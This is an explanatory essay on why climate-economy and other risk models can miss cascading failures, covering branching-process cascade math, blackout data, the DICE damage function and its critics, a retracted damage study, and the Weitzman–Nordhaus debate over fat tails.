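# Why climate and financial risk models miss cascading catastrophes, and whether AI risk models do too

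## What is a cascading catastrophe, and what must a risk model contain to show one?

A cascading catastrophe is a disaster in which one failure raises the probability or the size of the next, so that the total harm far exceeds the first shock. Blackouts are the standard example. When a transmission line trips, the lines around it carry more load, and some of them trip too. In August 2003, a failure spread this way across a sizable part of north-eastern North America and tripped several hundred high-voltage lines, according to Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues in *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (2006).

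A risk model is a set of equations, or a diagram with numbers attached, used to estimate how often bad things happen and how much damage they do. Governments use risk models to estimate the cost of global warming, banks use them to decide how much capital to hold, and researchers have recently begun building them for AI. Critics in climate economics and finance have long complained that these models leave out cascades, and that the way they are built guarantees this.

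### Risk, tails and links between failures

Safety engineers define risk by what can happen, how likely it is and what follows if it does. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a calculation, which multiplies how often something sets off a chain of events by the probability that the chain runs to its end and by the harm at the end. For example, if a household leaves a pan unattended 50 times a year, and each time there is a one in 10,000 chance of a $20,000 kitchen fire, the risk is $100 a year.

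That $100 is an average, and how far you can trust an average depends on the tail of the distribution. A distribution has a thin tail if extreme outcomes become improbable so fast that they hardly affect the average, and a fat tail if they affect it substantially. For example, adding the tallest person alive to a full stadium barely changes the average height, but adding the richest person alive greatly raises the average wealth.

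Dobson and colleagues explain that the risk from large blackouts depends on how quickly the probability of a blackout falls as its size increases. If the probability fell exponentially, which is a thin tail, large blackouts would add almost nothing to the total risk and a planner could reasonably ignore them. If it follows a power law, so that each doubling in size cuts the probability by the same factor, the tail can be fat enough for large blackouts to carry as much risk as small ones, or more. They find a power law in simulated grids at a critical load, and they cite evidence that the North American grid runs close to that load.

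Fat tails often come from links between failures. Two events are dependent if one changes the probability of the other. For example, a child is more likely to have flu if his brother has it. A common cause is one condition that makes several supposedly separate failures happen together, such as a power cut that stops the fridge, the router and the doorbell. If a pump and its backup each fail independently one time in 100, both fail together one time in 10,000. If they also share a room whose cooling fails one time in 1,000, and that failure stops both pumps, they fail together about eleven times as often, though each pump on its own is only slightly less reliable. Shared rooms are a real worry in nuclear plants, and *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a manual for the US nuclear regulator,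 lists them among the things analysts are unsure how to model.

Feedback occurs when an effect acts back on its own cause. For example, shoppers who fear a shortage of toilet paper buy all of it and cause the shortage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of a communications failure that hinders emergency crews, which delays repairs and prolongs the failure. Feedback can also run across networks. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) describe power outages that cause internet outages, which cause further power outages. But feedback can also stabilize a system, as a thermostat does, so an analyst has to establish its direction and strength case by case.

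Endogenous risk is risk created by how the people or parts in a system react to events and to each other. It accounts for much of the danger in power grids, epidemics and failing banks. Some disasters, such as earthquakes, involve very little of it. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, points out that a town's collapse has no effect on the probability of the next earthquake. An insurer can therefore estimate the expected damage by multiplying the chance of a quake by the share of buildings that would fall.

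### How one failure becomes ten

The simplest model of a cascade has a single number in it. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. (Engineers write it λ.) One initial failure then causes R failures in the next round, those cause R² in the round after, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the rounds shrink and the sum has a neat form:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

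| R | Expected total failures per initial failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Small errors in R matter most in the bottom half of the table. An analyst who puts R at 0.9 when the true value is 0.95 underestimates R by about 5% but underestimates the total number of failures by a factor of two. The same 0.05 error at R = 0.5 changes the total only from 2 to 2.2. An analyst whose model has no R counts one failure per initial failure, whatever the state of the system. Better data on how often the first failure occurs will not fix this, because the model leaves out the failures that follow, which make up nine in ten of the total when R is 0.9.

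The average cascade size is also a poor guide to what an observer would see. In the version that Dobson and colleagues use, the number of further failures from each failure follows a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of rare independent events. With R at 0.9, about 41% of initial failures cause nothing further, and more than half of all cascades stop at one or two failures in total. The mean is still 10 failures, with a standard deviation of 30. Somebody who watched a few dozen incidents could easily conclude that the system was fairly safe. Dobson and colleagues estimate that when R is close to 1, it can take 1,000 to 10,000 real or simulated blackouts to determine the probability of large ones.

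At R = 1 the distribution becomes a power law and the formula stops giving a finite answer. Above 1, failures often multiply until nothing is left to fail or something stops them, such as operators cutting off customers to reduce the load on power lines. The size of the system therefore keeps real losses finite, but the limit it sets can be very high.

In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) measured R using ten years of records from a North American utility. They grouped 8,864 automatic line outages into 5,227 cascades, starting a new cascade after a gap of more than an hour and a new round within the same cascade after a gap of more than a minute. The first rounds contained 6,254 outages, and later rounds contained 2,610. Dividing the later outages by all outages gives an average R of 0.29, or about 1.4 outages for each initial one, which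 is far from a catastrophe.

R averaged 0.29, but it rose as cascades continued. Outages in the first round caused 0.18 further outages each, those in the second round 0.38, then 0.52, then 0.68, after which the figure levelled off, noisily, at around 0.75. The average is low because short cascades vastly outnumber long ones. Raising R from 0.18 to 0.75 in the formula raises the total from 1.2 to 4. A cascade that continues past its first few rounds is therefore much more dangerous than the average suggests, and a model with one fixed R would understate the danger when an accurate estimate matters most. Dobson and Carreras note that conventional risk analysis can supply the distribution of initial outages. A model needs another way to estimate how those outages spread.

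R also depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, simulated cascades on a standard test grid and tracked three kinds of failure together: tripped lines, customers cut off, and parts of the network left isolated. They found that the grid was closer to the critical point once they counted the links between these kinds of failure. In a hypothetical pair of networks, each failure might cause on average 0.5 failures in its own network and 0.4 in the other. Two teams that study the networks separately will each calculate an average total of 2 failures, including the first, while a team that studies them together will find that R is 0.9 and the total is 10. The same problem arises with banks that lend to one another.

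### A wrong number or a missing mechanism

A model can get a cascade wrong in two ways. It may have a wrong parameter, such as an R of 0.5 instead of 0.9, which better data can correct. Or it may be missing a mechanism because it contains no R at all, and only this is a structural fault. In statistical terms, Touzet and colleagues make the same distinction between estimation error, which comes from too small a sample and normally shrinks as data accumulate, and approximation error, which comes from the model's simplifications and remains however much data arrives.

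A practical test of a risk model is whether a user could reach the right answer by changing its inputs. A standard Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows carry probabilities from causes to effects, fails this test when the right answer depends on feedback. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that its arrows may not form a loop. Unless someone extends the network, it cannot directly represent feedback, whatever probabilities the user enters.

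Drouin and colleagues separate parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty for regulators, but they concede that some parameter changes amount to subtle changes in the form of the model. An obvious case is an R that someone has fixed at zero and forgotten about.

A model with no R can still give a decent average if its harm figure comes from complete past losses, including knock-on damage. A home insurer, for example, does not model how flames spread from the kitchen to the roof. It uses the total cost of past fires, which already includes roof damage. This works as long as the record contains enough large events and R stays roughly where it was. The average is unreliable if the system has become more heavily loaded or more tightly linked since the record began, or if the worst cascades have yet to happen. Leaving out the mechanism therefore does not prove that a model's answer is wrong,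 but it does mean that the model cannot show when R changes.

### Five assumptions that can hide a cascade

1. Extreme losses have a ceiling, or are too rare to matter. With a thin tail this is true and saves work. With a fat tail it can discard most of the risk, and in climate economics the "dismal theorem" takes the point to its limit, with rare disasters dominating the entire calculation.

2. Components fail independently. Modellers seldom believe this, but the alternative is laborious. Jackson and colleagues count the pairs: a model with five parameters has ten possible correlations to estimate, and one with ten parameters has forty-five.

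3. The system recovers. Real systems often do. Assumed resilience is the stronger idea that a system absorbs a shock and returns to its previous path whatever the size of the shock. Schweitzer describes a different pattern, in which a system holds steady up to a threshold and then breaks down abruptly, and in which breakdown is fast while recovery is slow and costly. A lake that survives one drought may not survive a second that arrives before it has recovered.

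4. The list of scenarios is complete. Analysts leave some scenarios out knowingly, for want of time or method; Drouin and colleagues mention fires started by earthquakes. Others are missing because nobody has thought of them. No calculation can cover these, which is why nuclear regulators also insist on safety margins, several layers of defence and continued monitoring.

5. The past is a fair sample of the future. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers send fraudulent messages to steal passwords. If a hundred attempts fail, a naive model treats the next as one more draw from the same lottery, although the attackers have learned from all hundred.

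Each of these can be reasonable, and modellers in every field use some of them. They also don't all bias estimates in the same direction. Leaving out scenarios lowers an estimate, but Jackson and colleagues note that leaving out interactions can raise or lower it, because defenders react as well as attackers. Engineers also deliberately choose pessimistic inputs, which may partly offset what a model's structure omits. Determining whether the models fail systematically therefore requires examining particular models and the size of their errors.

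Climate economics and finance are natural places to look for an answer because governments, regulators and banks have relied on their risk models for decades, and critics have challenged those models for about as long.

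## How do climate-economy models turn warming into losses?

Economists estimate the cost of global warming with integrated assessment models, which combine climate, economy and policy in one set of equations. The most widely used is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the Yale economist William Nordhaus has been revising since about 1990. The US government, among others, has used DICE to calculate the social cost of carbon, the total damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Officials use that figure to decide whether a rule on car exhausts, for example, is worth its cost.

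### The DICE model, step by step

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, set out the latest version, DICE-2023. It treats the world as one economy that makes one good, and it advances in steps of five years. Each step works like this:

1. The economy produces output from capital (machines and buildings), labour and productivity. Population follows United Nations projections, and productivity follows a path that the modellers choose in advance.
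2. Production emits greenhouse gases. Emissions per dollar of output fall by about 1.5% a year at first, and governments can pay to cut them further.
3. The gases build up in the air and warm the planet, with a delay. In the long run each doubling of carbon dioxide adds 3 °C, which is the central scientific estimate, though the true figure could be a good deal higher.
4. Warming destroys a share of output. The equation that converts warming into this loss is the damage function.
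5. People consume part of what remains and invest the rest, which becomes capital for the next step.

One equation holds most of the economics:

Output = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity. Λ is the share of output that goes on cutting emissions, and Ω is the share lost to warming. The damage function is shorter still:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

T is the warming since 1765, in °C. The coefficient appears in a draft that Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) circulated under the same title. The formula gives a loss of 3.1% of output at 3 °C and 12.5% at 6 °C.

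A tonne of carbon dioxide does damage for centuries, so modellers have to decide how much a loss in 2100 counts today. They use a discount rate, which works like an interest rate in reverse. At 4% a year, $100 of damage 75 years from now counts as about $5 today, compared with about $47 at 1%. The rate in DICE-2023 starts at 4.5% and declines over time. The social cost of carbon is the sum of the discounted differences in consumption between two runs of the model, one of which has an extra tonne of emissions.

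In Barrage and Nordhaus's DICE-2023 model, the social cost of a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020 is $66 under current policies. A constant discount rate of 5% lowers this to $32, and a rate of 1% raises it to $485. Tripling the damage coefficient has a smaller effect, raising the figure from $50 to $124 if governments follow the policy that comes out best in the model. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) introduced a newer, more detailed model that gives $185 at a discount rate of 2%, close to the $176 that DICE-2023 gives at the same rate. Much of the dispute over the price of carbon is therefore about discounting. The agreement between the models is only mildly reassuring, though, since two models that leave out the same things will also agree.

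### What the damage function rests on

Barrage and Nordhaus added three figures to get the 3.1% loss at 3 °C. They took 1.6 percentage points from a review of published studies and 1 point from a study of tipping points in the climate system, then added 0.5 points for whatever else is missing. They note that the studies in the review generally omit extreme events, biodiversity loss, ocean acidification and social unrest. The best-supported figure therefore leaves out much of what people fear about climate change, and the 0.5 points meant to make up for this are their own judgment.

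They also chose a quadratic curve, a shape that recent reviews support. But they fitted it to estimates for warming of up to 4 °C, and in the draft they put a "warning label" on its use for larger increases.

The late Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proposed a steeper damage function in 2012. It keeps a squared term and adds a much higher power:

Ω = 1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

The table compares it with DICE-2023 and with Barrage and Nordhaus's more pessimistic alternative, a quadratic in which 3 °C of warming reduces output by 9%.

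| Warming | DICE-2023 | Pessimistic quadratic | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 0.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 9% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 5.5% | 16% | 8.9% |
| 6 °C | 12.5% | 36% | 50% |

DICE and Weitzman's function give nearly the same losses up to 3 °C of warming, but differ by a factor of four at 6 °C. Economic records can't settle which is right at 6 °C, because the world has warmed by only about 1.5 °C so far. Weitzman chose the loss at 6 °C by judgement, so his curve is no better founded there than DICE's quadratic. But it shows that a modeller can match DICE across the range where evidence exists and still get a catastrophe outside it.

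### Why the economy in the model recovers

Suppose income grows by 2% a year for 75 years, ending up 4.4 times as high as it started. If warming then reduces it by 12%, it is still 3.9 times its starting level. If warming instead takes one percentage point off growth every year, income ends up only 2.1 times as high as it started, which is less than half of what it would have been without warming.

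Economists distinguish between damage to the level of output and damage to its growth. A drought that ruins one harvest lowers a farm's output for a year, but the next harvest can be normal. A drought that strips away the topsoil lowers every later harvest too, and if such droughts recur, the losses accumulate. *Assessing socioeconomic risks of climate change through integrated modelling* (Chang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) lists the treatment of long-term economic impacts among the main unsolved problems in the field.

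Climate damage in DICE falls almost entirely on the level of output. The damage term in the output equation, Ω, removes a fraction of what the economy would otherwise produce, while productivity and labour follow their given paths. If the temperature fell back to its 1765 level, Ω would drop to zero and output would return to nearly the path it would have followed without warming. This resilience is an assumption built into the equation rather than a finding about how economies recover. Damage also depends directly only on the current temperature, so the speed of warming makes no difference, and how long the planet has been that warm matters only indirectly.

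The model has one feedback, in which lower output reduces investment, which reduces the capital stock and lowers output again. If people save a constant share of their income, a lasting 1% loss of output eventually reduces the capital stock by 1%, which reduces output by a further 0.3%, and so on. This is the simple cascade formula with R, the number of further failures per failure, equal to 0.3. The feedback multiplies the initial loss by about 1.4, so a permanent 12% loss grows to about 17%. But R here is the exponent on capital in the output equation, which stays at 0.3 whether the world warms by 1 °C or 10 °C, so the modelled economy never becomes more fragile as the damage mounts.

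In the 2023 draft, world output under current policies rises from $118 trillion in 2015 to $774 trillion in 2100, with warming of about 4 °C. Warming would have to destroy about 85% of output to make the world poorer in 2100 than it was in 2015, and the damage function reaches that level only at roughly 15 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus do not want it used at such temperatures. A user could put in a steeper curve, and a steep enough one could cut output to almost nothing in a given year. Even then, productivity would keep rising, and output would recover if the planet cooled. No damage function can produce a collapse in which people lose the ability to produce, because the model takes productivity growth as given.

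Whether a loss outlasts its cause matters less for slow warming than for sudden shocks. The planet will not cool for centuries, so a loss that lasts only as long as the warming is still close to permanent. But the effects of a sudden shock, such as a failed harvest or a flooded port, can outlast the weather that caused it.

The assumed growth also affects how much the model discounts future losses, because an extra dollar counts for less when it goes to someone richer. Growth also makes those losses larger in dollars, because damage is a share of output. The results therefore depend heavily on the growth forecast, the part of the model with the worst record. The 1992 version of DICE put world output in 2100 at $109 trillion, less than the current version gives for 2015. Part of the gap comes from a change in how economists convert currencies. Barrage and Nordhaus write about the rest, "The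 history of output projections is a complete disaster."

### The charges by Pindyck and Stern, and the defence

The best-known criticisms appeared in one 2013 issue of the *Journal of Economic Literature*. Robert Pindyck of MIT argued that the damage function is arbitrary. Physics limits what a modeller can assume about how carbon dioxide warms the planet, but no economic theory implies that damage rises with the square of temperature rather than the cube. There are also no data on how an economy performs after 5 °C of warming. Pindyck concluded that the models create an illusion of precision and are close to useless for setting policy.

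Nicholas Stern of the London School of Economics argued that the models grossly underestimate risk. Climate scientists leave out dangers they cannot yet quantify, and economists then assume growth that continues regardless of warming, mild damage and a narrow range of possible outcomes. Each of these lowers the estimate of risk. Stern's deeper objection was that by assuming continued growth, economists more or less assume that future generations will be better off, when the question is whether warming could make them worse off by destroying land, capital and institutions or by causing mass migration and war.

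Some official forecasters have accepted part of this. In *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025), the UK's fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), cites Stern in warning that studies that extrapolate linearly from the past could understate future damage. It thinks its own estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. But it adds that economies may adapt better than expected, as many businesses did during Covid, which came with far less warning than climate change.

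Defenders of DICE value its simplicity and do not claim that it is realistic. Barrage and Nordhaus write that a model is not supposed to be an exact replica of the world, and that a simple one shows the issues more clearly for questions about trading consumption today against consumption later. Simplicity also makes DICE transparent, since anyone can read the damage function and object to it, as Pindyck and Stern did. The model is also adjustable. For example, *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) adds deaths from changing temperatures and leaves the rest of DICE unchanged. *En‑ROADS June 2023* (2023), from the non-profit Climate Interactive, describes a public simulator in which users can swap one damage function for another and compare the losses.

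The defence works well against Pindyck's criticism. An arbitrary number does limited harm if everybody can see and change it, and for moderate warming the number is not entirely arbitrary, because it draws on a body of studies. The defence is weaker against Stern's criticism, because the model has no input for damage to productivity, and a user who thinks warming could cause such damage would have to rewrite the model.

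The history of DICE also gives Stern some support. The damage coefficient nearly doubled between the 2016 and 2023 versions. Rerunning the 1992 version gives a social cost of carbon of $18, compared with $61 in the 2023 draft. If the errors had been random, you would expect some large downward revisions to damages. But changes in discount rates and output forecasts account for part of the rise in the social cost of carbon, so not all of it is a correction of earlier underestimates of damage.

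The size of the coefficient matters for policy. In DICE-2023, the policy with the best balance of costs and benefits allows 2.6 °C of warming by 2100. If the modeller uses the pessimistic quadratic, or a discount rate of 2%, limiting warming to 2 °C has the best balance instead.

### What climate scientists think of the damage estimates

In February 2026 the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, published *Recalibrating Climate Risk*. The report uses expert elicitation, a structured way to get estimates from specialists where data are lacking. According to Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources*, the researchers consulted 68 climate scientists from 12 countries through a survey and workshops, and kept their answers anonymous. They asked how well damage functions capture climate risk, how the models should treat uncertainty, whether GDP is a sensible measure of loss,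 and what would improve the estimates.

The scientists largely agreed that current damage functions are too low. Their main objection was that people suffer from heatwaves, floods and droughts, while the models run on global average temperature. The report gives the example of the Texas winter storm of 2021, which barely moved the global average and cost about $195 billion after the power grid failed. (A cold snap is an odd choice to illustrate damage from warming, and the loss was under 1% of US output that year, but it does show how little an average can reveal.)

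They also objected to the assumption that systems recover between shocks. Down To Earth's *Climate risks far exceed what traditional economic models assume, new report warns* cites the report's example of Puerto Rico, where Hurricanes Irma and Maria struck in 2017 and Fiona in 2022. The island had not fully recovered from one hurricane before the next struck, so its grid grew weaker each time. Another argument is that weighting losses by their share of output can understate them. Farming makes up only about 4% of world GDP, so an economist using this method could conclude that the end of agriculture would cost 4% of GDP, when the loss would presumably be much larger.

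Jesse Abrams, the earth scientist who led the work, said that current models "systematically underestimate climate damages" because they cannot capture cascading failures and thresholds. The report proposes its own damage functions. According to *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary by the research library Altiorem, these give losses of 43% to 88% of output at 3–4 °C of warming, at least eight times what the DICE formula gives.

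The scientists are well placed to judge whether global average temperature is a good guide to floods and heatwaves, and whether uncertainty grows as the planet warms. But they have no special knowledge of how far trade, prices and new technology would reduce the losses, and an estimate that 88% of output would be lost depends mostly on those things. Many of them seem to have felt this too. Net Zero Investor's *‘Toolkit is broken’* reports that the scientists were reluctant to comment outside their discipline, which the report describes as "an important finding itself". That reluctance is also a reason to put less weight on the economic numbers. Carbon Tracker was not neutral either, since it had already published an attack on the same models in 2023, as its own summary of the report mentions.

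Economists have expressed similar doubts, and the objection about expertise does not apply to them. Howard and Sylvan (2016), in *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd*, surveyed experts on the economics of climate change and reset the 2013 version of DICE to match their views on damages and discount rates. In most scenarios, the social cost of carbon rose more than tenfold. The discount rate again explains some of the increase, but these experts also expected more damage than the models included.

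### A high estimate that went wrong

In a *Nature* paper published in April 2024, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) used records from regions within countries to measure how much temperature and rainfall affect economic growth, and for how long. Measuring the duration was an advance, because earlier researchers had tended to assume that the effect on growth either vanished at once or lasted forever. They estimated that climate change would cut world income by 19% within 26 years, compared with a world without further climate impacts, at a cost of $38 trillion a year by 2049. Their estimate for 2100 was a 62% cut, about three times as high as similar earlier estimates, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

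The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors that publishes climate scenarios for banks to use, adopted the new damage function. According to Altiorem, the network's estimate of the loss at 3 °C by the end of the century rose from between 7% and 14% of world GDP to around 30%. The OBR also relied on the study.

In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. One team found that much of the result depended on data from a single country, Uzbekistan. According to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the Uzbek figures for 1995–1999 used market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices, while the figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source. The economy therefore seemed to leap between 1999 and 2000. When the critics left Uzbekistan out, the estimate fell to a level consistent with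 earlier research.

The other critique came from Christof Schötz, of PIK and the Technical University of Munich, who pointed out that the study had treated regions as more independent than they are. If two neighbouring regions boom and slump together, they provide less than two regions' worth of evidence, and an analyst who counts them as two will be overconfident. Schötz argued that a proper correction would leave the results statistically insignificant. So a study that critics accused of exaggerating climate damage had treated linked things as separate, a version of the mistake that other critics find in models that understate the damage.

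The authors accepted most of this and revised their analysis. The central estimate for mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper in December 2025, planning to submit a new version. They maintain that their broad conclusions still agree with the wider literature. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still leaves out links between distant regions in the same economic zone.

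The DICE formula gives a mid-century loss of about 1.6%, and even the bottom of the revised range is more than three times that. The retraction is therefore poor evidence that DICE is right. It does show that a loss estimate inflated by a currency conversion in one country can pass peer review and be used in bank supervision. Other high estimates are also disputed. In *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, Pielke (2026) alleges major errors in two other prominent studies, one of which attributes $28 trillion of losses to fossil fuel companies.

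*When Forecasts Meet Reality* (Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, May 2026) tested damage functions more systematically. It took the International Monetary Fund's five-year growth forecasts, which don't account for changes in the climate, and adjusted them for the losses implied by various damage functions. If a damage function is right, the adjusted forecasts should be closer to actual growth. The best damage functions reduced the forecast error by at most about 6%. The most severe wrongly implied that several economies had shrunk over the previous decade.

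This is decent evidence that the highest estimates overstate the damage at present temperatures, but much weaker evidence about a hotter world, as Emmerling and colleagues acknowledge. They tested the damage functions on the years 2011 to 2019, leaving out the financial crisis and the pandemic so that other shocks would not obscure the effect of the weather. That is a sensible way to look for a small, steady reduction in growth. But a calm decade at about 1 °C of warming contains almost no information about whether a 6 °C world would lose an eighth of its output or half of it.

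## Can rare extreme outcomes dominate the whole calculation?

Nobody knows how likely the world is to warm by 6 °C or more, or how bad that would be. Weitzman argued in 2009 that when a disaster's damage has no known upper limit and there is little data about it, the rarest and worst outcomes can contribute more to the expected loss than all the others combined. In the extreme case, they make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Nordhaus argued over the next two years that its conditions seldom hold.

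The dispute matters because officials choose climate policies using cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of cutting emissions with the average benefit over many possible futures. If that average depends mostly on futures whose probability nobody can estimate, the comparison is of little use.

### Why limited data leave a fat tail

Suppose you have taken a new bus ten times, and it was never more than a few minutes late. You have a fair idea of the average delay but a poorer idea of how much the delay varies, because those ten days may have been unusually quiet. If the bus is an hour late on the eleventh day, it is more likely that the service is more erratic than it looked than that a regular service has had a one-in-a-trillion delay.

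A careful forecaster therefore averages over all the spreads that fit the data, which fattens the tail. If delays follow a normal distribution (the thin-tailed bell curve) and you know its spread exactly, the chance of a delay five standard deviations above the average is about one in 3.5 million. If you have to estimate the spread from ten trips, the chance is about one in 3,700. Your forecast then follows Student's t-distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of the distance from the average. More trips bring the two forecasts closer together, but however many you take, sufficiently extreme delays remain vastly more likely under the second forecast.

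*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) applies this reasoning to how much people will consume about two centuries from now. The unknown spread stands for how strongly the climate, and with it the economy, responds to greenhouse gases, and scientific studies correspond to the bus trips. Weitzman shows that the tail becomes fat even if the underlying distribution is not a bell curve. But the proof assumes that, before seeing any data, the forecaster believes the probability of a very large spread falls only as a power of its size. A forecaster who starts out more confident that the spread is small gets a finite answer. Weitzman responds that the answer then depends on that initial confidence, which did not come from the data.

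There is also a physical reason to expect a fat tail. Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without feedback it would be about 1.2 °C, but warming causes further warming. For example, it melts ice, and the darker surface underneath absorbs more sunlight. If each degree of warming causes a further g degrees through feedback, climate sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g), which is the cascade formula with g in place of R. A g of 0.6 gives 3 °C, 0.8 gives 6 °C and 0.9 gives 12 °C, so modest uncertainty about g produces a long tail of very high temperatures.

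Weitzman estimated from 22 published studies that climate sensitivity had a 5% chance of exceeding 7 °C. Those studies mostly left out slow feedbacks, such as methane escaping from thawing permafrost, which one estimate said would add 0.067 to the feedback gain, g. Including that small addition raises the temperature with a 5% chance of being exceeded from 7 °C to about 11.5 °C. Weitzman rounded the result to a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, but called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

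### How the expected loss becomes infinite

A fat tail is not enough to make the expected loss infinite. The harm also has to grow fast enough as the outcomes get worse. Economists measure harm with a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. A common choice is

U(c) = c^(1−α)/(1 − α)

where c is consumption as a share of today's level and α measures risk aversion. If α is 2, utility is −1/c. Halving consumption then costs 1 unit of utility, halving it again costs 2, and halving it a third time costs 4. There is no limit to how bad things can get as consumption approaches zero, and this is true whenever α is above 1.

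Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, reduced the problem to a race between two powers. Suppose that the probability density of consumption near zero behaves like c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected utility adds up density times utility over all levels of consumption, and near zero that product behaves like

c^k × c^(1−α) = c^(k+1−α)

The area under a power of c down to zero is finite only if the exponent is above −1, so expected utility is finite only if k + 2 − α is positive.

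Weitzman worked with marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, because its average gives today's value of a guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. Marginal utility is c^(−α), so its average is finite only if k is greater than α − 1. This is stricter than the condition for a finite expected loss, so when k lies between α − 2 and α − 1, the expected loss is finite but a guaranteed extra unit is worth an infinite amount.

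Suppose consumption c will be between zero and today's level, with density (k + 1)c^k. With α = 2 and k = 2, both conditions hold, since k + 2 − α is 2 and k + 1 − α is 1. Expected utility is −1.5 and expected marginal utility is 3. With α = 3.5 and k = 1, k + 2 − α is −0.5 and k + 1 − α is −1.5, so neither average exists. The table shows the results an analyst would get by ignoring all outcomes below a cutoff.

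| Lowest consumption included (share of today's) | Expected utility, α = 2, k = 2 | Expected utility, α = 3.5, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.49 | −3.5 |
| 1% | −1.50 | −14.4 |
| 0.01% | −1.50 | −158 |
| 0.0001% | −1.50 | −1,598 |

In the right-hand column, the chance that consumption falls below 1% of today's level is only one in 10,000. But lowering the cutoff from 1% to 0.01% makes the expected loss about eleven times as large, and lowering it further has a similar effect. The expected loss an analyst reports therefore depends largely on the cutoff they chose.

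Weitzman's own version makes extreme falls in consumption more likely, because it gives the logarithm of consumption a fat tail. In Nordhaus's version, each further hundredfold fall in consumption cuts the probability by the same factor. In Weitzman's, the fall must be roughly squared each time to cut the probability by a constant factor, going from hundredfold to ten-thousandfold to hundred-millionfold. Expected utility is therefore infinitely negative for every α above 1.

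This would make cost-benefit analysis unusable, because if a guaranteed unit of future consumption is worth an infinite amount, securing it justifies any sacrifice today. The discount rate would stop mattering too, because an infinite benefit is still infinite after you discount it by 99%.

### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but found the theorem's conditions too limited to cover a wide range of uncertain situations. The 2010 draft classifies problems by how the best policy changes as an analyst includes ever rarer events. For example, planners deciding how far from a geological fault people may build might start with earthquakes that happen at least once a century and settle on 100 metres. They then add the thousand-year earthquake, the ten-thousand-year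 one and so on. If the distance hardly changes, the problem has *tail irrelevance*. If it rises substantially but settles down, the problem has *weak tail dominance*. If it goes to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000 and never settles, no best policy exists and the problem has *strong tail dominance*, which is the only case the dismal theorem describes.

Nordhaus thought the utility function was unrealistic when consumption is near zero. Suppose an asteroid might wipe out humanity and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should pay, whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in 10^1,000,000. But people routinely accept tiny risks of death when avoiding them is expensive. Nordhaus also warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over all the other possible disasters. Weitzman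 (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, called this rhetorical excess. He counted only about half a dozen other serious candidates, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems, and thought each might deserve its own rough estimate.

Nordhaus objected to how Weitzman averaged the upper tails of the 22 climate sensitivity studies. Averaging the error margins of a poll of ten people and a poll of 10,000 gives a much wider margin than pooling the answers. Weitzman replied that the studies were more like different models than like samples from one population, and that he would still find the numbers disturbing if the chance he had put at 5% were really 2%.

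Nordhaus also proposed an upper limit on how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide could cause. Ice cores covering 400,000 years show carbon dioxide and temperature moving together. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, this correlation overstates the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature, and so provides a ceiling. Nordhaus put it at about 11 °C per doubling and suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12 °C. But the ice cores record a world no more than a few degrees hotter than today's, and feedbacks could be stronger in a hotter one. Weitzman quotes two climate scientists, Allen and Frame, who wrote that beyond 4 °C "it is inherently hard to say where the warming will stop". The theorem is also about damage, which a limit on temperature does not cap.

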